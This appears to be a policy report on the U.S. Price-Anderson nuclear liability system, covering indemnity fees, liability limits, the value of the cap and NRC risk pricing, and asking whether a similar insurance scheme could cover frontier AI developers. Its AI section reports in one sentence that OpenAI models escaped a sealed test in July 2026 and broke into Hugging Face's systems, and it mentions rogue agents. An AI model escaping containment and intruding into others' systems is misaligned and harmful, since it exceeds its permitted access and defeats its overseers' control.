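The radiation threshold therefore excludes an accident that frightens people into leaving and damages the local economy but exposes nobody to much radiation. This is partly reasonable, because the waivers mainly remove disputes over fault, and a large release is a good reason to stop arguing about fault. But a family that lost two weeks' wages because of an evacuation also has no practical way to investigate a reactor operator's conduct, whether the dose was large or small.

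Even after a declaration, claimants always have to prove that the release caused their injury. This was the main problem for people who blamed an illness on the accident, because a cancer caused by radiation usually looks the same as any other cancer.

Victims, operators and insurers can all ask the NRC to declare an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. If the NRC publishes a notice asking for information and then reaches no decision within 90 days, the request counts as denied unless the NRC extends the deadline. The NRC also licensed the reactor and supervised its safety, so it may hesitate to make the declaration, and a delay favours the defendants. Numerical criteria reduce this risk because outsiders can compare measured doses with the published thresholds.

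### Seven thousand dollars for half a billion

The fee for federal indemnity depends on a reactor's heat output and on how much the NRC promises to pay:

| Federal indemnity | Yearly fee per MWt | Yearly fee for a 250 MWt reactor |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million to $500 million | $30 | $7,500 |
| $300 million to $399 million | $24 | $6,000 |
| $200 million to $299 million | $18 | $4,500 |
| $100 million to $199 million | $12 | $3,000 |
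| $1 million to $99 million | $6 | $1,500 |

No reactor pays less than $100 a year. A plutonium plant pays a flat $5,000.

Only the top band seems to matter now. Large reactors get no indemnity, and smaller ones carry at most $74 million of private cover, which leaves at least $486 million of indemnity. The lower bands made sense before 1982, when the industry's own cover was gradually replacing the government's. They also show that each $100 million of indemnity costs about $6 per MWt, whether it is the first $100 million above the operator's cover or the last. A private insurer would charge more for the first, because many more accidents would reach it.

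The operator of the 250 MWt reactor pays $7,500 for $500 million of indemnity, a rate on line (the premium divided by the coverage limit) of 0.0015 percent. ANI's rate for a site with one large reactor is 0.22 percent, nearly 150 times as high. Some difference is reasonable, since ANI pays from the first dollar and the NRC pays only after the private policy has run out.

The break-even point is:

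$500,000,000 ÷ $7,500 = about 67,000 years

The fees would not cover the expected payments if accidents used up the full indemnity more than once in every 67,000 years of operation. Payments for smaller accidents would make the fees even less adequate. A research reactor that pays the $100 minimum would have to average at least five million years between full losses for its fees to cover them.

Hanson's draft puts the probability of a core-damage accident at 0.05 over ten years, almost certainly for the whole country. Spread across 94 reactors, that is about one accident in 19,000 reactor-years. If 28 percent of those accidents did enough harm to exhaust the indemnity, there would be one such accident in 67,000 reactor-years, and the fee would roughly break even. Most core-damage accidents should do less harm than that, because a containment building would hold much of the radioactive material,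 as it did at Three Mile Island. The estimate is for large reactors, though, and is of little use for judging a new 250 MWt design.

The fee could therefore be about right, or even too high, for some reactors. If so, that is largely luck, because Congress chose $30 in 1957, long before anyone had a useful estimate of how often reactors would fail. That $30 was worth about $270 in 2019 dollars. But inflation has reduced the value of the $500 million indemnity by the same proportion, so the rate on line for a reactor of a given size has stayed the same for almost 70 years.

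Congress gave the NRC little control over this fee. For commercial reactors, 42 U.S.C. 2210(f) fixes it at $30 per megawatt of thermal capacity and lets the NRC reduce it only when required private coverage rises above $60 million. The NRC can't charge a commercial operator more for a bad safety record or a site near a city.

The NRC has more freedom with reactors licensed under section 2134, which mainly covers medical therapy and research and development. It may lower the fee for these reactors, and the statute requires it to write criteria that consider the reactor's type, size, location and "other factors pertaining to the hazard". But the schedule in Part 140 applies the same bands to all reactors and uses heat output as the only measure of hazard.

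A reactor's location can affect how much private insurance its operator must buy, but it doesn't affect the fee. If the 250 MWt reactor were close to a large city, its operator would need $74 million of private insurance instead of $55.5 million. The NRC's maximum payment would fall to $486 million and the fee would stay at $7,500, but an accident would be much more likely to require the full $486 million.

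### What happens above the limit of liability?

The limit of liability for a large reactor is about $16.3 billion, the sum of the two industry layers and the surcharge. The operator, its suppliers and the other reactor owners owe victims nothing beyond that, although Congress could later tax the industry. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, an international convention would contribute at most about $57 million more, which would make little difference after an accident of that size.

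If a federal court finds that claims may exceed the limit, payments beyond 15 percent of the limit (about $2.4 billion) need the court's approval. The court can then adopt a plan for dividing what remains, including a reserve for injuries that may not appear for years. Without such a plan, payments to the people who sued first could use up the money before others knew they were ill.

The President has 90 days after the court's finding to send Congress an estimate of the shortfall, possible sources of money and at least one compensation plan. The Act says that Congress will do whatever it decides is necessary to provide "full and prompt compensation". This is a political commitment with no set amount or source of money, and one Congress cannot force a later Congress to spend. Congress would face enormous pressure to help after a nuclear disaster, but victims could not sue it for failing to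 approve a plan.

Opponents of two plants that Duke Power was building in the Carolinas argued that the liability limit, then $560 million, was unconstitutional because it could deprive people of compensation for injuries and property damage without due process of law. A federal district court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed its decision in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978).

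The Court treated the limit as ordinary economic regulation, which judges uphold unless Congress has acted arbitrarily or irrationally. The justices accepted that encouraging private companies to build reactors was a legitimate aim and that an accident causing damage above the limit was very unlikely. They also thought victims received a fair substitute for their ordinary right to sue: an assured fund, easier claims after an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, and Congress's commitment to act if the fund ran out. Claims from the Three Mile Island accident, nine months after the decision, did not come close to the limit.

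The ruling settled whether Congress may cap liability, but $560 million was still a guess about what an accident might cost. For the 2021 report, the NRC collected estimates from operators' licence renewal applications. Each came from a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that estimates how often accidents would happen and how bad they would be. The NRC looked at the most expensive accident in each model, and the economic costs outside the plant ranged from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion, according to Hanson's draft.

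The industry's $16.3 billion of cover is more than twice the cost of the least expensive of these accidents. It would pay only 29 percent of the cost of the most expensive, leaving $40.5 billion uncovered. The draft also gives a figure of more than $200 billion in 2011 dollars for the damage from Fukushima, and the industry's cover would pay about 8 percent of that.

These figures are not direct estimates of legal claims, because some economic losses give nobody a right to sue, and some claims, such as those for illness, may not appear among economic costs. The Fukushima figure probably includes cleanup at the plant, because the draft compares it with the cost of cleaning up Three Mile Island. It also covers three damaged reactors, and the NRC has since required American plants to add protection against similar events. Even so, the draft says that a severe accident in the United States could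 cost more than the two layers can pay.

### How much is the free protection worth?

A company that does not have to insure against a loss, or pay for it afterwards, receives something of value even if the loss never happens. Economists have tried to estimate that value for each year a reactor operates:

| Estimate | Value per reactor-year | Limit of liability considered |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell (1990) | About $60 million | The limit before 1982 |
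| Dubin and Rothwell (1990) | About $22 million | The higher limit set in 1988 |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) | About $2.3 million | The higher limit set in 1988 |
| Congressional Budget Office (2008) | About $600,000 | The limit after the 2005 amendments |

For a 1,000 MWe reactor at full power, these amounts range from about 7 cents to $6.85 per megawatt-hour, without adjusting the older ones for inflation. The cap would be a major subsidy at the high end, but at the low end it would be worth less than ANI's yearly premium, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated the cap's value at under 1 percent of the cost of power from a new plant.

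Part of the decline comes from changes in the law. An accident costing $10 billion would have left $9.44 billion unpaid under a limit of $560 million, and $2.66 billion unpaid under the 1988 total of $7.34 billion. Today it would leave nothing unpaid.

Most of the rest comes from assumptions about very rare accidents. Dubin and Rothwell used the price of private insurance and an estimate of the worst possible accident to work out how often losses would exceed the limit. Heyes and Liston-Heyes redid the calculation after correcting what they regarded as an error in the inputs, and the answer fell by about 90 percent.

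This sensitivity is unsurprising. ANI's premiums are consistent with one full loss in about 456 years or one in 11,000, depending on what the premium pays for. The premiums also cover losses only up to $500 million, while the value of the cap depends entirely on losses more than 30 times as large, which insurers have never had to price.

A simple version of the calculation shows how much depends on each assumption:

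value of the cap per reactor-year = yearly chance of the accident × (damage − limit of liability)

The next table uses today's limit of $16.3 billion.

| Accident | How often, per reactor | Damage | Value of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest of the operators' worst cases | 1 in 19,000 years | $6.05 billion | Nothing |
| Most expensive worst case, after one in ten core-damage accidents | 1 in 190,000 years | $56.8 billion | $213,000 |
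| Most expensive worst case, after every core-damage accident | 1 in 19,000 years | $56.8 billion | $2.1 million |
| Damage on the scale of Fukushima | 1 in 19,000 years | $200 billion | $9.7 million |
| Most expensive worst case, at the rate inferred from premiums in 1981 | 1 in 400 years | $56.8 billion | $101 million |

The last row is not believable for today's reactors, given the American record since 1990. The third and fourth rows also overstate the danger at most plants, because they are calculated as if every core-damage accident caused a disaster outside the plant. The second row may be more accurate for a plant near expensive property, but its one-in-ten chance of a very large release is only an illustration. An average reactor's figure could be lower still, because many of the worst cases cost less than $56.8 billion.

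On these numbers, a value below a few million dollars a year seems more likely than $22 million or $60 million. The main reason for doubt is that the models may be wrong about the worst accidents. They might leave out a common cause, such as an earthquake that damages several reactors and blocks the roads emergency crews need. If the true chance were ten times higher, every positive value in the table would also be ten times higher.

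Many companies could not pay for all the damage if the cap did not exist, which is another problem with the word "subsidy". An operator with $5 billion of assets cannot pay $50 billion, and bankruptcy would protect its shareholders from the rest. Without the Act, victims might receive less, because the owners of other reactors would have no duty to contribute.

When critics call the Act a subsidy, the industry replies that it has cost taxpayers almost nothing. Hanson's draft also says that the Act has met its objectives "at a negligible cost to the public". This is fair as a description of federal spending on commercial reactor accidents. Private insurers paid the claims from Three Mile Island, and no later accident at a large American reactor has needed federal money.

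But the absence of payments is weak evidence of what protection against such rare events is worth. If core damage happens once in 19,000 reactor-years, the most likely number of accidents in the roughly 3,500 reactor-years since 1990 is zero, so the record would probably look the same whether the cap was worth $200,000 or $10 million a year. If a disaster did exceed the limit, taxpayers would bear the cost only if Congress chose to pay. Otherwise the victims would bear it, and federal accounts would still show almost no cost.

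The industry's two main arguments also seem to conflict. It says the Act costs the public almost nothing, but also that companies would leave nuclear power without it. In *Duke Power*, the Supreme Court accepted a finding that the two plants at issue would probably not have been completed without the Act. Yet a benefit worth perhaps $600,000 a year seems too small to decide whether anyone builds a plant costing billions.

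Both claims can be true if companies care about more than the average loss. A manufacturer might refuse to sell a $1 million valve if the sale carried even a tiny chance of bankrupting the firm and no insurer would sell it enough cover to remove that chance. The cap removes that chance, which can be worth far more to the manufacturer than the expected damage, and the expected damage is all most of these estimates try to measure.

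## How much risk judgment does the NRC exercise in pricing?

The NRC exercises very little risk judgment in pricing. It does not set premiums for private insurance, and when it decides how much coverage an operating reactor must carry, it does not consider how likely that reactor is to have an accident. It has risk models for all the country's commercial power reactors, but it uses them to choose what to inspect and to judge how serious a fault is. Congress gave the NRC no discretion to use these models in setting the largest sums. Elsewhere the NRC could use them but has chosen simpler measures.

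### Seven decisions, and who makes them

| Decision | Who makes it | Rule | Does the reactor's own risk count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary cover for a large reactor | ANI chooses what to offer, and the NRC requires it | The most that insurers sell at reasonable cost | No |
| Primary cover for a smaller reactor | NRC | A fixed sum, or heat output times a population factor | Partly: size and neighbours, but not the chance of an accident |
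| Premium for the primary layer | ANI | Six characteristics and underwriters' judgment | Yes, including operating history |
| Retrospective premium | Congress set the maximum, the NRC adjusts it for inflation and ANI calculates the bills | The same maximum for every large reactor | No |
| Indemnity fee | Congress for commercial reactors, the NRC for research and medical ones | Dollars per megawatt of heat | Size only |
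| Exemption for a closed reactor | NRC, normally at the owner's request | Lawful and in the public interest | Yes, mainly how far the spent fuel has cooled |
| Extraordinary nuclear occurrence | NRC, after an accident | Radiation and harm outside the site | No, only what the accident did |

Even the exemption, the one NRC decision that depends on a reactor's own condition, rests largely on general findings. According to Arceneaux and colleagues, the NRC used several studies of spent fuel accidents at closed plants to decide how to review exemption requests. An owner has to show that its fuel has cooled enough, so the NRC can compare the plant with a standard instead of estimating its risk from scratch.

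The NRC has more to decide when a plant fits none of Part 140's categories. Two companies, SHINE and NWMI, have permits to build plants that make molybdenum-99 for medical use. Part 140 sets no amount of cover for such plants, so in 2021 the NRC staff were weighing each one's technology, size, hazards and purpose. SHINE planned to carry $1.5 million, which is also the fixed amount for a reactor of 10 kWt to 1 MWt. The company may have adopted that figure without estimating what an accident would cost.

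### Powers the NRC lacks, and powers it leaves unused

The NRC cannot set ANI's premium, require more primary cover than insurers sell, or charge a badly run commercial reactor a higher indemnity fee. It probably cannot vary retrospective premiums by risk either. These limits apply to nearly all the money in the system.

The NRC has other powers that it does not use. It could:

- add a reactor's design, containment or safety record to the formula for smaller reactors;
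- raise the $74 million ceiling on cover for those reactors, up to the most that insurers sell;
- require some of them to carry that maximum, which would also bring them into the secondary layer;
- vary the indemnity fee for research reactors by hazard as well as by heat output;
- check whether ANI's price for additional cover is reasonable;
- reduce a closed reactor's cover without waiting for a request, since the eCFR confirms that it may grant exemptions "upon its own initiative".

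In 2021 Doane told the NRC's commissioners that the Act gave them "a fair amount of discretion and flexibility". Most of that discretion concerns reactors below 100 MWe, and all 94 power reactors then operating were larger. The NRC's choices will matter more if companies build the small reactors they are now designing.

### What the NRC knows about a reactor's risk

The NRC defines risk with three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. A probabilistic risk assessment answers them by following possible accidents step by step. Suppose a plant loses its outside electricity supply once in 50 years. One time in 1,000, all its backup generators then fail, and one time in ten after that, the crew cannot restore cooling. The yearly chance of core damage by this route is:

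1/50 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 500,000

These numbers are illustrative, but a real model adds up the frequencies of many such sequences in the same way to get the reactor's core damage frequency.

The NRC's target for this frequency is less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. Its target for a large early release, one that escapes before people nearby can protect themselves, is less than once in 100,000 reactor-years. The NRC uses both targets as substitutes for its 1986 health goals, which are harder to calculate. Under those goals, accidents at a plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to an average neighbour's risk of sudden accidental death, and the plant's operation should add no more than 0.1 percent to the local risk of dying from cancer.

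The first study of this kind was done in 1975, but the method spread only after 1988, when the NRC asked every operator to look for weaknesses in its own plant. In 1991 the NRC extended the request to fires, earthquakes, floods and other external threats. It later built its own Standardized Plant Analysis Risk models and checked them against the operators' models. By 2021 it had 68 models for 94 units, presumably because similar units at one site can share a model.

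The NRC uses the models when it writes rules and when it decides which equipment and staff actions inspectors should focus on. The models also support three oversight programmes.

The NRC has inspected and assessed operating plants through its Reactor Oversight Process since 2000. The process covers reactor safety, radiation safety and security, and the NRC responds more strongly when a plant's performance declines.

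Within that system, the NRC uses the Significance Determination Process to decide how much an inspector's finding matters. Suppose an inspector discovers that a backup pump would not have worked for three weeks. If the model gives a yearly chance of core damage of 1 in 100,000 with the pump and 5 in 100,000 without it, the fault added:

(5/100,000 − 1/100,000) × 21/365 = about 1 chance in 430,000

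The NRC makes a similar calculation for events in plants' operating records through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. It ranks the events by how much they raised the chance of core damage and publishes the results every year. In 2020 the ten-year trend was downward in six of eight categories and flat in the other two.

None of these results is used to set a premium, a fee or an amount of cover, but the NRC has much of what it would need to calculate a premium. Multiplying an accident's frequency by the damage estimates in operators' licence renewal studies gives an expected yearly loss, the starting point for an insurance price.

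It is less clear whether the estimates are accurate enough to set charges. When the NRC reviewed operators' studies of external threats, the core damage frequencies differed by several orders of magnitude from plant to plant. For earthquakes, some of the difference came from the plants' designs and locations, and some from the analysts' methods and assumptions. The NRC's standard models should reduce that problem, but Arceneaux and colleagues still describe the uncertainty as potentially high. An uncertain model can help an inspector decide which pump to check first, but to set charges the NRC would have to compare plants, and errors would lead it to charge some operators too much or too little.

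Inspection findings barely distinguish one reactor from another. The NRC recorded 422 findings in 2019 and rated more than 99 percent of them as having very low safety or security significance, so at most four in the whole country were rated higher.

The NRC's July 2026 licensing proposal would make wider use of risk-informed alternatives to fixed requirements, according to Power Magazine. The proposal does not change the insurance rules.

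### How NRC findings reach ANI's premium

The NRC's judgments affect one price indirectly. ANI considers a reactor's operating history, including its "regulatory performance", so a fault that the NRC rates as significant can lead to a surcharge.

The NRC has no say in how much weight ANI gives to its findings, and an operator cannot predict what a finding will cost. Because so few findings are above the lowest level, ANI must either react to minor ones or treat most reactors about the same in this respect.

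ANI's premium is also a weak check on the NRC's work. ANI's engineers might find a hazard that NRC inspectors missed, but the engineers' visits mostly concern everyday operation.

### What the insurance reviewers check

Federal agencies have to justify to the Office of Management and Budget the paperwork they require. In its *Final Supporting Statement for 10 CFR Part 140* (2024), the NRC estimated that its staff spend 1,372 hours a year on insurance filings, about two-thirds of one full-time job, at a cost of $411,600.

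The NRC expected 110 filings a year under Part 140, according to its *Part 140 Burden Spreadsheet* (2024). Of these, 94 were yearly guarantees that owners could pay their retrospective premiums, 14 were from companies whose reactors were not yet running, and two were from plutonium plants. The NRC estimated that an operator would need eight hours to prepare a guarantee and that each of the other filings would take one hour.

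According to the 2009 edition of the NRC's *Final Supporting Statement for 10 CFR Part 140*, reviewers check whether an operator's financial protection is adequate, whether its insurers are reliable and legally able to do business, and whether its finances have changed. If an owner refuses to pay a retrospective premium, they examine its accounts to see whether the NRC will have to pay instead. Reviewers normally finish within about a month. The checks assess whether a company could pay for an accident, not how likely its reactor is to have one.

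The NRC's estimate of staff time is not very reliable. In 2009 the agency allowed one hour for each of 151 filings. Its 2018 *Final Supporting Statement* gives 1,372 hours for only 102 filings, and the 2021 and 2024 editions repeat the same figure, so the agency seems to have carried it forward without recalculating it. In 2021 the NRC also expected no exemption requests over the next three years, but Palisades closed in 2022 and its owners asked for one. The estimate leaves out other work under Part 140, such as writing rules and reporting to Congress. Even if the true total were several times higher, most of it would still go to financial and legal questions.

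The NRC also sees little of the claims record that an insurer would use to set a price. By 2009 operators had sent it only five reports of alleged injury or damage, each three to five pages long. ANI has counted 243 incidents. Some of those involved suppliers or workers, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable, but ANI probably holds most of the detailed claims history.

### Why the NRC does not charge for risk

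Congress's rules explain how the largest sums work, but not why the NRC makes so little use of its freedom over smaller reactors. The NRC could also have asked Congress in its 2021 report for the power to vary premiums by risk, but the staff did not recommend this. Doane recommended the same amount, type and terms of protection for existing and future licensees.

The industry did not press for change either. At public meetings, reactor designers and industry groups told the NRC that it did not need to act immediately on the possibility that safer designs deserved different requirements. Perhaps the likely savings were too small to justify the effort, since private insurance costs little compared with a reactor.

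A more convincing explanation is that the NRC has stronger tools than a premium. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it can suspend the licence or order the operator to fix the problem. In March 2012, a year after the Fukushima accident, it ordered plants to obtain extra emergency equipment such as pumps and generators, and to install better instruments in their spent fuel pools. In 2013 it ordered stronger emergency vents, but only at reactors with designs similar to Fukushima's. A higher premium would have let each owner choose between installing the equipment and paying more.

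Writing about small reactors, Doane notes that the NRC already assesses the risk of accidents involving several units when it licenses a plant, even though its insurance rules largely ignore that risk.

This explains why the NRC does not use premiums to enforce its minimum standards, but it is a weaker reason to ignore differences among reactors that already meet them. A reactor with a core damage frequency of 1 in 11,000 years and one with a frequency of 1 in a million years both meet the NRC's target, although the first is about 90 times as likely to suffer core damage.

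Licence renewal leaves a similar gap. An applicant must study improvements that would reduce the risk of severe accidents and compare their costs with their benefits, unless the NRC has already considered such an analysis for the plant. But the regulation only requires the applicant to consider these improvements, so a favourable result does not by itself oblige it to make them.

Keeping safety regulation and pricing apart can also prevent conflicts of interest. An agency that sold coverage would have a reason to play down new evidence that a reactor was dangerous, because that evidence would show the agency had charged too little. After an accident, it would judge claims against its own fund. It might also tighten safety rules to protect that fund when the public benefit did not justify the cost. Congress had a similar concern when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both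 promoted and regulated nuclear power.

Federal indemnity already puts the NRC partly in this position, but the fees are so small that it gains almost nothing by misjudging a reactor. A large risk-based charge would worsen the conflict. It would also give operators a reason to contest inspection findings and perhaps to be less open about their own problems, which could make the oversight programmes less accurate.

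These are reasons to separate supervision from pricing, but they do not rule out risk-based charges. The NRC could estimate the risk while another body set the charge and held the money. ANI's use of NRC findings is a loose version of that arrangement. Some federal agencies openly combine supervision and pricing, as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation does.

### Would a risk-based charge make reactors safer?

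The main argument for a risk-based charge is that it would reward an operator for every reduction in risk, including reductions that no regulation requires. The size of the reward would depend on which losses the charge covered.

Suppose an improvement cuts a reactor's core damage frequency from 5 in 100,000 a year to 1 in 100,000. If the charge equalled the expected loss, the operator would save:

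yearly saving = 4/100,000 × average loss per core-damage accident

The table shows the result for three sizes of loss. The second column assumes that every core-damage accident causes the full loss. The third assumes that one in ten does and that the others cost nothing.

| Loss the charge covers | Yearly saving, every accident | Yearly saving, one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million, the primary layer | $20,000 | $2,000 |
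| $16.3 billion, all the industry's cover | $652,000 | $65,200 |
| $56.8 billion, the most expensive of the operators' worst cases | $2.27 million | $227,000 |

A $10 million improvement that lasted 20 years would have to save $500,000 a year to pay for itself, before interest. Pricing only the primary layer by risk would provide almost none of that saving, even if every accident used up the whole policy. Pricing all the industry's cover by risk would provide enough only if more than three in four core-damage accidents exhausted that cover, which seems unlikely given how well the containment building worked at Three Mile Island.

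Risk-based charges are therefore most justified for losses above the limit of liability, which nobody pays to insure today. With a charge that covered $56.8 billion in damage, the same improvement would pay for itself if a little more than one in five core-damage accidents caused that much damage.

Cheaper improvements would need a smaller financial incentive. The NRC began its plant-by-plant studies because experience had shown that such studies could reveal weaknesses an operator could fix at low cost. A $1 million repair that lasts 20 years needs to save only $50,000 a year to recover its cost. A charge for all the industry's cover would produce that saving even if only one core-damage accident in ten used up the cover.

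Researchers could use licence renewals to check whether such opportunities exist, by counting the improvements that passed the cost-benefit test but that operators never installed. If there were many, a charge could make a real difference, but if there were few, existing rules and the owners' own interests would already be capturing most of the worthwhile gains.

ANI's records could help show whether operators respond to price. A study could compare reactors with similar NRC findings but different surcharges, and see whether those that paid more went on to have fewer precursor events. This would be better than simply comparing reactors before and after a surcharge, which would be misleading because the NRC would often be demanding repairs at the same time. ANI would have to release data that it now keeps private.

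The NRC could test whether its models are good enough to set charges by having two teams independently assess the same reactors. A risk-based charge would be workable if both teams ranked the reactors in nearly the same order. If the ranking depended on who built the model, operators might lower their charges more by hiring a different analyst than by making their reactors safer.

The conflict of interest is harder to test with nuclear evidence. A test would need to show whether inspectors became more lenient, or operators more secretive, once large sums depended on inspection findings. No NRC finding now changes a reactor's premium by a published amount, so the evidence would have to come from another industry.

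## Could the two layers of private cover be copied for frontier AI developers?

Congress could order AI developers to carry both layers, but the nuclear rules would produce far less cover for AI than they do for reactors. In 2026 insurers sell only small policies for AI risks and are excluding those risks from many ordinary policies, so requiring developers to buy the most cover available would secure little. If six leading developers each promised the amount required for one reactor, the secondary layer would provide $948 million, compared with about $15.0 billion for reactors. To match the reactors' total, each developer would have to promise $2.5 billion towards accidents caused by its direct competitors.

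### What the proposals borrow

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes the closest copy of the nuclear system. It would apply special rules to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. The developer would be liable even if it had been careful, victims could sue only the developer, and its liability would be capped. Developers would have to insure against this liability.

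American nuclear law is milder because it removes most fault defences only after an extraordinary nuclear occurrence and still lets victims sue suppliers. Trout's definition is wider because it can include near misses. Three Mile Island did not meet the NRC's radiation test for an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, but under Trout's definition it might well count as an accident that could easily have been catastrophic.

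He would set the cap well above what developers could pay themselves. He suggests, for example, that raising it far beyond $200 billion would probably not make them any more careful. That figure is about 12 times the present limit for a large reactor and far more than private insurers could cover.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers insure one another through a mutual modeled on NEIL, the nuclear operators' own insurer. Conventional insurers would contribute some money and expertise. The mutual would also spread good practice and pay for safety research, which each company has a reason to leave to others. Government would cover losses too large for the industry. The report has authors at several insurers and at Anthropic and OpenAI, though they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

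A federal layer is also one of four recommendations in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Congress would prepare the layer now but wait for better data on AI losses before setting its size. The law would define in advance which failures qualify, how large the losses must be and who decides. CSIS wants to avoid a repeat of the roughly $1.4 billion dispute in which the drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether a 2017 cyberattack was an act of war.

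The law review article *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* has the widest scope. It proposes a government-backed system for harms from AI in fields such as health care and self-driving cars, with its own pricing model and oversight. It focuses mainly on compensating victims whose losses ordinary insurers cannot price. Price-Anderson covers one industry and was designed around a rare disaster.

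CSIS and Trout and colleagues both describe the nuclear system as two layers of private cover with government cover above them. That description was more accurate before 1982, when federal indemnity for large reactors effectively ended. A guaranteed federal layer would therefore give AI developers protection that the owners of large reactors no longer have.

The backstop would also have a cost even if it never paid a claim. A free guarantee is valuable to the company that receives it, as estimates of the nuclear cap's value show. CSIS, by contrast, says that if AI turns out to be insurable, the backstop would never come into use and so "would cost nothing". The government could charge for the guarantee, as Trout has proposed elsewhere.

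According to CSIS, Trout and colleagues sketched an AI version with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. Their report gives similar amounts for the nuclear layers, about $500 million and $13 billion, and they call the proportions in their diagram of an AI version illustrative. The AI figures are probably based more on the nuclear precedent than on any estimate of what an AI accident would cost.

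### What insurers will sell in 2026

For a large reactor, the NRC requires the most cover that insurers offer. That amount is easy to establish because ANI is the only seller. There is no equivalent policy for AI. The table compares ANI's limit with three examples of AI cover that CSIS reports.

| Cover | Most it pays | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| ANI's policy for a large reactor site | $500 million | Public liability from a nuclear incident |
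| OpenAI's cover, arranged by the broker Aon | $300 million | "Emerging AI risks" |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | $50 million | Failures of AI agents, systems that act with little supervision |
| Armilla AI | $25 million | Poor performance, false output and regulatory violations |

The OpenAI figure comes from an October 2025 Financial Times report that relied on unnamed sources, and it may have changed since. The two specialist insurers sell mainly to companies that build or use AI products, so their limits are only a rough guide to what a frontier developer could buy. Even so, $50 million is less than a tenth of the inflation-adjusted value of the $60 million policy that nuclear insurers offered in 1960.

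Meanwhile, ordinary business insurance is becoming less useful for AI. More than 60 insurers have filed to exclude AI risks, and by April 2026 state regulators had approved over 80 percent of the requests. Many insurers use standard wording that became available in January. W.R. Berkley, an insurer, proposed a broader exclusion for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's accusation alone could remove a company's cover. In July the body that writes the standard wording said it was drafting exclusions for AI agents too.

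Insurers have withdrawn less than these filings suggest. AIG, for example, has obtained permission to use an exclusion but says it has no current plans to do so. CSIS also reproduces a chart by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of policy. The chart marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. But a company needs only one policy that covers a given risk, so the chart does not mean that 80 percent of AI risks are uninsurable.

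Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue that fears about AI insurance will prove exaggerated. As CSIS reports, they point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to develop as it did for cyberattacks. Trout also found in 2025 that brokers expected existing policies to cover most kinds of AI loss seen so far.

Those have mostly been ordinary losses, such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy. But Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. These policies also limit the payout for any single mistake, often to much less than the policy's total. A developer could therefore have substantial insurance but almost none for the accidents that a Price-Anderson system is meant to cover.

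Insurers have good reasons to be cautious. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of AI deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. Selling policies to many of those businesses would not spread an insurer's risk. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by the underlying model from the policies they sell to its users. Users would then have to recover those losses from the developer, whose standard contract may limit its liability to the fees they paid over the previous 12 months.

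Insurers also know too little about the systems they would be covering. When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because of the model's hacking ability, it also made the model harder for underwriters to assess. ANI also had little claims history in its early years, but its inspectors could visit the reactors it insured.

A regulator that copied the nuclear rule would therefore have trouble defining "the maximum available". It might choose $50 million, or $300 million if it assumed other developers could buy an arrangement like OpenAI's. For cover specifically against catastrophes, the maximum might be close to zero. The requirement would also fall as insurers withdrew. Nuclear law has the same weakness in principle, but ANI's limit has risen over time.

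The regulator could instead set a fixed amount and let developers prove they can pay it from their own resources, as the Price-Anderson Act allows. Google or Meta could easily show it had $500 million. Victims would be protected up to that amount, but no outside insurer would have a reason to inspect the developer or the power to refuse it cover.

A captive, a subsidiary that a company sets up to insure itself, has the same drawback. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored this option. Captives can buy reinsurance, which would bring in some outside scrutiny, but a captive that kept all the risk would only move money within the company.

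The breadth of ANI's policy may be more useful to copy than its amount. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The two companies had no contract that covered this. CSIS notes that some cyber and technology policies might not pay for what a rogue agent does if they define a "user" as an employee or contractor. ANI's policy covers whoever may be liable for a nuclear incident, which avoids many disputes over such definitions.

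### Six companies in place of 95 reactors

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on AI in September 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The accord deals with internal controls and outside audits, but its signatories illustrate who might belong to a pool. A real pool might leave out Nvidia, which is mainly a chip maker. The table shows what each would owe if all six paid equally.

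| Size of the secondary layer | Each company owes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear maximum per reactor | $158 million | $948 million |
| Same total as the nuclear layer | $2.5 billion | $15 billion |
| Trout's upper estimate of what one company can insure commercially | $3.3 billion | $20 billion |
| Point at which Trout and colleagues consider a loss "societal-scale" | $8.3 billion | $50 billion |
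| Trout's example of a high cap | $33.3 billion | $200 billion |

At the nuclear maximum premium, the whole layer plus OpenAI's reported $300 million would total about $1.25 billion. Anthropic alone has agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. That case did not involve an accident, and a catastrophe fund would probably not cover it, but the settlement shows how small the nuclear premium is compared with the sums these companies already deal in.

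The yearly limit would need to change as well. At the nuclear limit of $24.7 million a year, a developer would take 101 years to pay $2.5 billion. If the yearly limit rose in proportion to the premium, it would be about $391 million, and the full payment would again take seven years.

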